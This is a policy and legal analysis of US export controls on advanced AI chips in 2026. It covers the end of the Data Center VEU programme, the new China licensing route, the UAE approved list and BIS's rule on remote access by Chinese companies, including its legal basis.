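Eleven companies had VEU status just before the December 2024 removals, and six had lost it by the end of 2025. Those six had Chinese or South Korean owners, while the five still listed (AMD, Applied Materials, Boeing Tianjin Composites, Lam Research and GE India) all belong to American groups. There is no public sign that compliance records influenced which companies lost their status.

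This matters for the programme because the threat of removal is supposed to keep companies honest. That threat is only as strong as the value of what a company would lose. Let b be the yearly benefit of the status after compliance costs, i the interest rate, and r the chance each year that the government will withdraw the status for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. If the company receives the benefit at the end of each year in which it still holds the status, the status is worth:

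b(1 − r) / (r + i)

Suppose the benefit is $10 million a year, the interest rate is 10%, and a company that cheats has a one-in-five chance of losing its status for it.

| Yearly chance of losing status through policy | Value of the status | Largest gain from cheating that the threat deters |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $100 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $45 million | $9 million |
| 25% | $21 million | $4.3 million |

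A company that expects to lose its status anyway has less reason to protect it. Fines and the Entity List deter cheating just as much after a change of policy, but they apply equally to companies that never sought approval, so they give companies no reason to accept vetting.

A company whose authorisation is revoked cannot take back what it told officials about its owners, customers and plans during vetting. That knowledge could help an honest company. For example, officials knew the Korean plants well by 2025, which may have made it easier to grant them annual licences.

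In the government's defence, it told applicants from the start that it could withdraw an approval, and it could hardly promise never to change its China policy for the sake of a few factories. Companies also benefited from the programme. CSMC had almost 14 years of licence-free supplies and Samsung about 12, although the wide approval of 2023 lasted only 26 months.

BIS could limit the damage by promising a fixed term, with early removal only for a breach or an urgent security reason. On the figures above, a guaranteed three years would be worth about $25 million to the company, which is more than an open-ended status with a 25% yearly risk of removal. The government would have less freedom to change its mind until the term ended.

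BIS could easily state the reason for each removal in the rule itself. In 2009 it wrote that the suspensions were not the result of prohibited activities, so suppliers, banks and other governments could see that the companies had done nothing wrong. It left that statement out in 2024 and 2025. Anyone who reads only the 2025 rule cannot tell whether Samsung lost its status because it had diverted American equipment or because the US government had changed its policy.

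## What replaced the data-centre programme, and which checks were kept

No single programme replaced the Data Center VEU. In January 2026 BIS opened a licensing route for certain AI chips bound for China, which the data-centre branch had excluded. In July it listed organisations in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that could receive AI chips without a licence. In November it repealed the data-centre branch and began to require licences for data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country.

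### Licences for H200-class chips to China

The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. Officials now decide applications for these chips case by case if the exporter supplies a set of certifications. Otherwise, the old presumption of denial applies.

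The relaxation covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licences to reexport the same chips from Singapore, or to ship them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Johor. One reason for the limit may be that an American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the United States.

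Several of the certifications protect the American market and have no counterpart in 15 CFR 748.15. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that the total TPP of the product shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product went on sale. For example, if American customers have received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau together can receive up to 200,000 in total. BIS sets no separate limit for each buyer, so one company could in principle buy the whole amount.

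A US-based laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test every shipment in the United States. It chooses a sample and confirms the computing performance, memory bandwidth and other specifications in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that relied on it then lose case-by-case review until they name another. The test protects against a seller shipping a faster chip than it declared, but does not show who will use the chip.

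The certifications about the buyer are closer to the Data Center VEU application. The exporter must provide:

- a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks, which must prevent remote access by military and other prohibited users
- a list of intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or have their ultimate parent there
- a description of the buyer's physical security
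- if the buyer rents out its machines, confirmation that it will not pass on AI models trained on them to anyone whom the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees

For a data centre in China, the list of remote users would include nearly all the customers. BIS asked Data Center VEU applicants for much the same information, but those companies signed their own undertakings to the US government. Here the exporter certifies what the buyer has told it. A dishonest buyer has to mislead only its supplier, which may have no staff in China to check the answers and could lose the sale if it presses the buyer too hard.

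BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, using "any methods it deems appropriate". That could include a post-shipment verification, but the rule does not secure advance consent to visits, and the Chinese government can still refuse them. BIS also sets no schedule for updating the list of remote users after delivery.

BIS expects the change to bring 100 more licence applications a year. It estimates the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application, which is as implausibly low as its estimates for the VEU programme.

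BIS justifies the rule by the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. It says the conditions provide more transparency and should keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Licensing also keeps each order under official review. The argument against the rule is that its customer checks depend on Chinese operators turning away users connected to China's military and describing their customers to a foreign government, which some operators may be unwilling or not free to do.

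### The list of approved organisations in the UAE

Officials make far fewer decisions under the arrangement for the UAE. BIS set it out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, which took effect on 10 July 2026. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the ultimate consignee and all the end users appear in Supplement No. 8 to part 740. (The questionnaire for VEU applicants was also a Supplement No. 8, but to part 748.) The approved organisations are:

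- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, two AI companies based in the UAE
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries

Any other company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion, which is also how companies apply for VEU status. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company. The VEU committee also has a 30-day limit, but its count can pause. The Defense and Energy departments can each block a VEU approval, but they have no formal role in the UAE decision.

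BIS does not specify what a company must submit to receive AI chips, or how the Secretary should judge the request. But for Strategic Trade Authorization, a licence exception for other sensitive goods in the same rule, it says it will consider an applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. BIS also does not describe any vetting of the first organisations on the list. Its stated reasons concern the UAE as a country: military cooperation, more than $1 trillion of UAE investment in the United States, a technology agreement of May 2025, and the UAE's own export controls. BIS also has an export control officer stationed there.

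The approvals of G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after they began. BIS explains that the two companies will have to apply in the ordinary way if they have not become US companies by then. Under the regulation, the authorisations end on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a careful supplier would want to see that notice even if both companies became American in time. BIS does not define what would make either company American, which could mean a new headquarters, place of incorporation or owners. It also does not explain what should happen to chips delivered before an approval lapses.

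VEU approvals have never had an expiry date, so the UAE rule is stricter in that respect, but it is much looser in others. A validated end-user can receive goods only at its listed sites, whereas the UAE rule's address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved". A note allows delivery to any of a company's addresses in the UAE, but it refers to goods under Strategic Trade Authorization, which neither company may use. The rule also has no limit on quantity.

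The approval does not override part 744 of the EAR, so the new restrictions on supplying computing power to Chinese companies apply to approved firms too. If G42 sold its servers to an unlisted company in Dubai, it would need a licence, because all end users must be on the list. It is less clear whether a cloud customer in Dubai counts as an end user, since it never receives a chip.

The main argument for a list like this is speed. A supplier needs no licence to export to the named buyers, and BIS expects the rule as a whole to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year. US authorities can also act directly against the eight American companies if they break the rules. But the published safeguards are thin. The May 2025 agreement may contain security commitments that the rule does not reproduce, but suppliers and other governments have not seen them and so cannot judge them.

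### The repeal and the licences for five more countries

BIS released the third rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (RIN 0694-AK50, 91 FR 74970), on 15 November 2026. It took effect on publication four days later as an interim rule, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS attributed the drafting to others, stating in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

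The rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, its country tiers, its control on advanced AI model weights and two of its licence exceptions. It also removed the Data Center VEU, along with the detailed security conditions for Universal and National VEUs, which CustomsMobile still showed in the regulations on 26 August 2026. The National Law Review confirms that the General VEU remains available. BIS also kept the rule that extends American control to advanced chips made abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan can still be subject to the EAR after a foreign company builds it into a server.

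The repeal in November 2026 formally amended the regulations, which also settled, in practice, an argument about how BIS had abandoned the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, in November 2025 to determine whether the May 2025 press release was itself a rule.

BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the older one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. According to the National Law Review, officials decide applications for the five countries case by case, considering national security, the strength of the country's export controls and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. The VEU committee also considered the host country's export controls,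 so ordinary licensing keeps that check.

In these five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt only if the supplier reports each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. The report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its ECCN and TPP, the quantity and the date.

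The supplier's monthly reports arrive much sooner than a Data Center VEU's half-yearly reports did. BIS should learn by 1 February 2027 of a server shipped on 2 January, whereas the half-yearly report would have been due on 15 July. But the supplier reports only the shipment, so if the data centre moves the server in March, the monthly report will not show it, and the operator does not have to file an inventory report.

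### The 12 million TPP threshold

Section 744.24, the most important part of the November rule, requires a licence to send advanced computing items to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The requirement also covers a data centre that starts doing so after the chips arrive.

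Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100 chips at 15,840 TPP each. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents chips to the local subsidiary of a Chinese company.

| H100 chips rented | Total TPP | Licence needed under 744.24? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 700 | 11,088,000 | No |
| 757 | 11,990,880 | No |
| 758 | 12,006,720 | Yes |
| 800 | 12,672,000 | Yes |

If the customer grows from 700 chips to 800, the operator needs a licence before it provides the 758th, even if no new chip enters Norway. Customers cross the threshold with fewer chips as chips become more powerful. If each chip had twice the H100's TPP, this customer would cross it at its 379th.

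The calculation is less clear when the operator has several Chinese customers. The National Law Review describes the threshold as applying to access for "a company", while WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at a data centre. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has 6.3 million TPP and together they have 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence under WilmerHale's description but probably not under the National Law Review's, so a cautious operator would count both customers' TPP together.

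Operators must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that runs a customer's work across 500 chips in Norway and 300 in Finland would count 800. It is less clear how to count chips for an on-demand customer that uses 1,000 on Monday and 50 on Tuesday.

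TPP measures speed, so section 744.24 limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not how long it can use them. A Chinese company that rents 757 H100s for a year stays below the threshold. At a third of their peak speed, those chips would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 25 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The largest models now take more than ten times as many operations as the rented chips would perform, so the threshold should hinder the training of the most advanced models much more than the training of smaller ones.

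A customer could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. It would then have 7,000 chips, and perhaps none of the operators would need a licence. The operators might count as linked if the customer connected their sites, but an operator that did not know about the other nine could hardly take them into account.

BIS requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to examine who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. A supplier should obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, and must warn the data centre about later changes of use. Suppliers have much less to gain from not asking questions because, as the law firm Katten explains, BIS presumes that they know of a prohibited use if the data centre refuses to provide enough information.

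After delivery, the duty falls on whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. According to WilmerHale, BIS made no exception for American-run data centres. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a licence under the five-country exemption but still need one under section 744.24 to rent 800 of them to a Chinese customer.

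Katten notes that the control also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. This is the most demanding part of the rule for an operator. A Norwegian AI company might rent 5,000 chips and sell access to its chatbot to customers in several countries, one of them Chinese. The data centre would have to learn from the company who those buyers are, then decide how much of the chips' capacity serves them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information they need.

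BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, because it does not consider them the same security threat. The system must have no other purpose or use, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese retailer could use 5,000 chips to rank products, but would lose the exemption if it also ran a chatbot on them. An operator would need usage logs and some knowledge of the customer's software to notice the chatbot.

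Section 744.24 applies to every foreign data centre with covered chips, including the many that would never have sought VEU status. It also uses the supplier's strongest means of getting information, which is to withhold chips until the data centre answers. The rule addresses a real gap. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese companies that could not buy the chips themselves.

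BIS also learns less about an ordinary site than it would have about a validated one. An operator that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company may not have to report anything to BIS. Under the October 2024 rules, a Data Center VEU would have named that customer in its half-yearly report and described how the customer used the chips.

### The old checks against the new rules

The table compares the three rules with the Data Center VEU as BIS first wrote it in October 2024. For the January and July rules, "not mentioned" means the published rule has no such provision. For the November rule, it means neither BIS's summary nor the law firms' accounts describe one. BIS can still add conditions to individual licences, and it may have private commitments from the companies on the UAE list.

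| Check | Data Center VEU | China licences, January 2026 | UAE list, July 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior vetting | Committee of four departments approves the company unanimously | Officials review each application | Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days | Only when a transaction needs a licence |
| Control plan | Required, with computing power for each end use | Not mentioned, but exporter describes the buyer's physical security | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
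| On-site review | Company agrees to visits in advance | Not mentioned, but BIS may confirm facts by any method | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Customer checks | Operator explains its checks and lists its customers | Exporter describes the buyer's checks and lists certain remote users | Not mentioned, but part 744 applies | Supplier keeps records of the data centre's checks, including ownership |
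| Scheduled reports | Twice a year, from the operator and reexporters | Not mentioned; laboratory certifies each shipment | Not mentioned | Monthly, from suppliers, for exempt shipments to the five countries |
| Duty to report changes | Prompt report of any material change | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but use above the threshold needs a licence |

The general duty in section 764.2(g) to correct statements made to BIS still applies under all three rules. For example, it covers an exporter that certifies a list of remote users to BIS. But it requires little of a UAE company whose request contained few statements, or of a data centre that dealt only with its supplier.

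Ordinary end-use checks also continue, so officials may still visit even where no on-site review is listed. However, data centres no longer agree in advance to a review of how they meet their security commitments, and under these rules they may not have made any such commitments.

How the rules treat an American company now depends more on the country than on the site. If Microsoft sends 10,000 chips to its own data centre in Johor, BIS must receive a report of the product, quantity and end users the next month. If it sends them to Abu Dhabi, the UAE rule requires no such report, even if the buildings, staff and customer checks are identical. Direct shipments from the United States to Abu Dhabi still appear in export filings.

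### Whether BIS can regulate remote access

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises BIS to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out computing power moves no item across a border, and for years BIS advised that the service was outside the EAR. In the November rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and argues that a change in an item's end use counts as an in-country transfer. On this reading, an operator that starts renting 800 H100s to a Chinese company has transferred the chips by changing their use, even though they are still in the same rack.

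WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Congress described as expanding the agency's authority to cover remote access through cloud services. The bill has not become law. BIS's support for it suggests, but does not prove, that the agency lacked this authority, since agencies also support legislation to remove doubt about powers they think they have. WilmerHale concludes only that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

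Some parts are easier to challenge than others. BIS has long required licences for exports when the supplier knows that the buyer will put the goods to a prohibited use. Blocking a new shipment to a data centre that serves Chinese companies is a familiar kind of control, even if the use is new. A licence requirement is harder to justify for a foreign operator that received its chips years ago and now wants to sell computing time to a foreign customer.

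The transition provision is even harder to interpret. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to covered companies before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that keeps serving the same customer has not changed the use of its chips, so it is unclear what transfer the licence would authorise. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences relate to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that BIS does not specify which arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

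The dispute also covers earlier deployments. In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. The National Law Review article criticises BIS for now treating this wording as always having covered rented computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

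According to WilmerHale, BIS considers that an existing requirement in section 744.23 already applied where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that broke it to disclose this voluntarily. A small site can therefore be below the new threshold and still be covered by the older requirement. If a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to a Chinese company, the customer has only 9.5 million TPP but 60% of the site. If a site with 10,000 rents out 2,000, the new threshold matters instead, because the customer has 31.7 million TPP and 20% of the site.

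Many operators would have had reason to think they were complying. As late as 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued guidance that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop activities that were otherwise consistent with the EAR. That condition gives BIS some room to argue that it never approved the rentals. An operator facing a penalty could reply that BIS had told the industry for over a decade that such services were outside its rules.

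Because the usual route to judicial review is closed, a company is most likely to raise these questions when BIS refuses it a licence or tries to penalise it. Congress could settle the matter for future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act. If it does not do so before the next Congress meets in January 2027, the new Congress would have to start again with a new bill.
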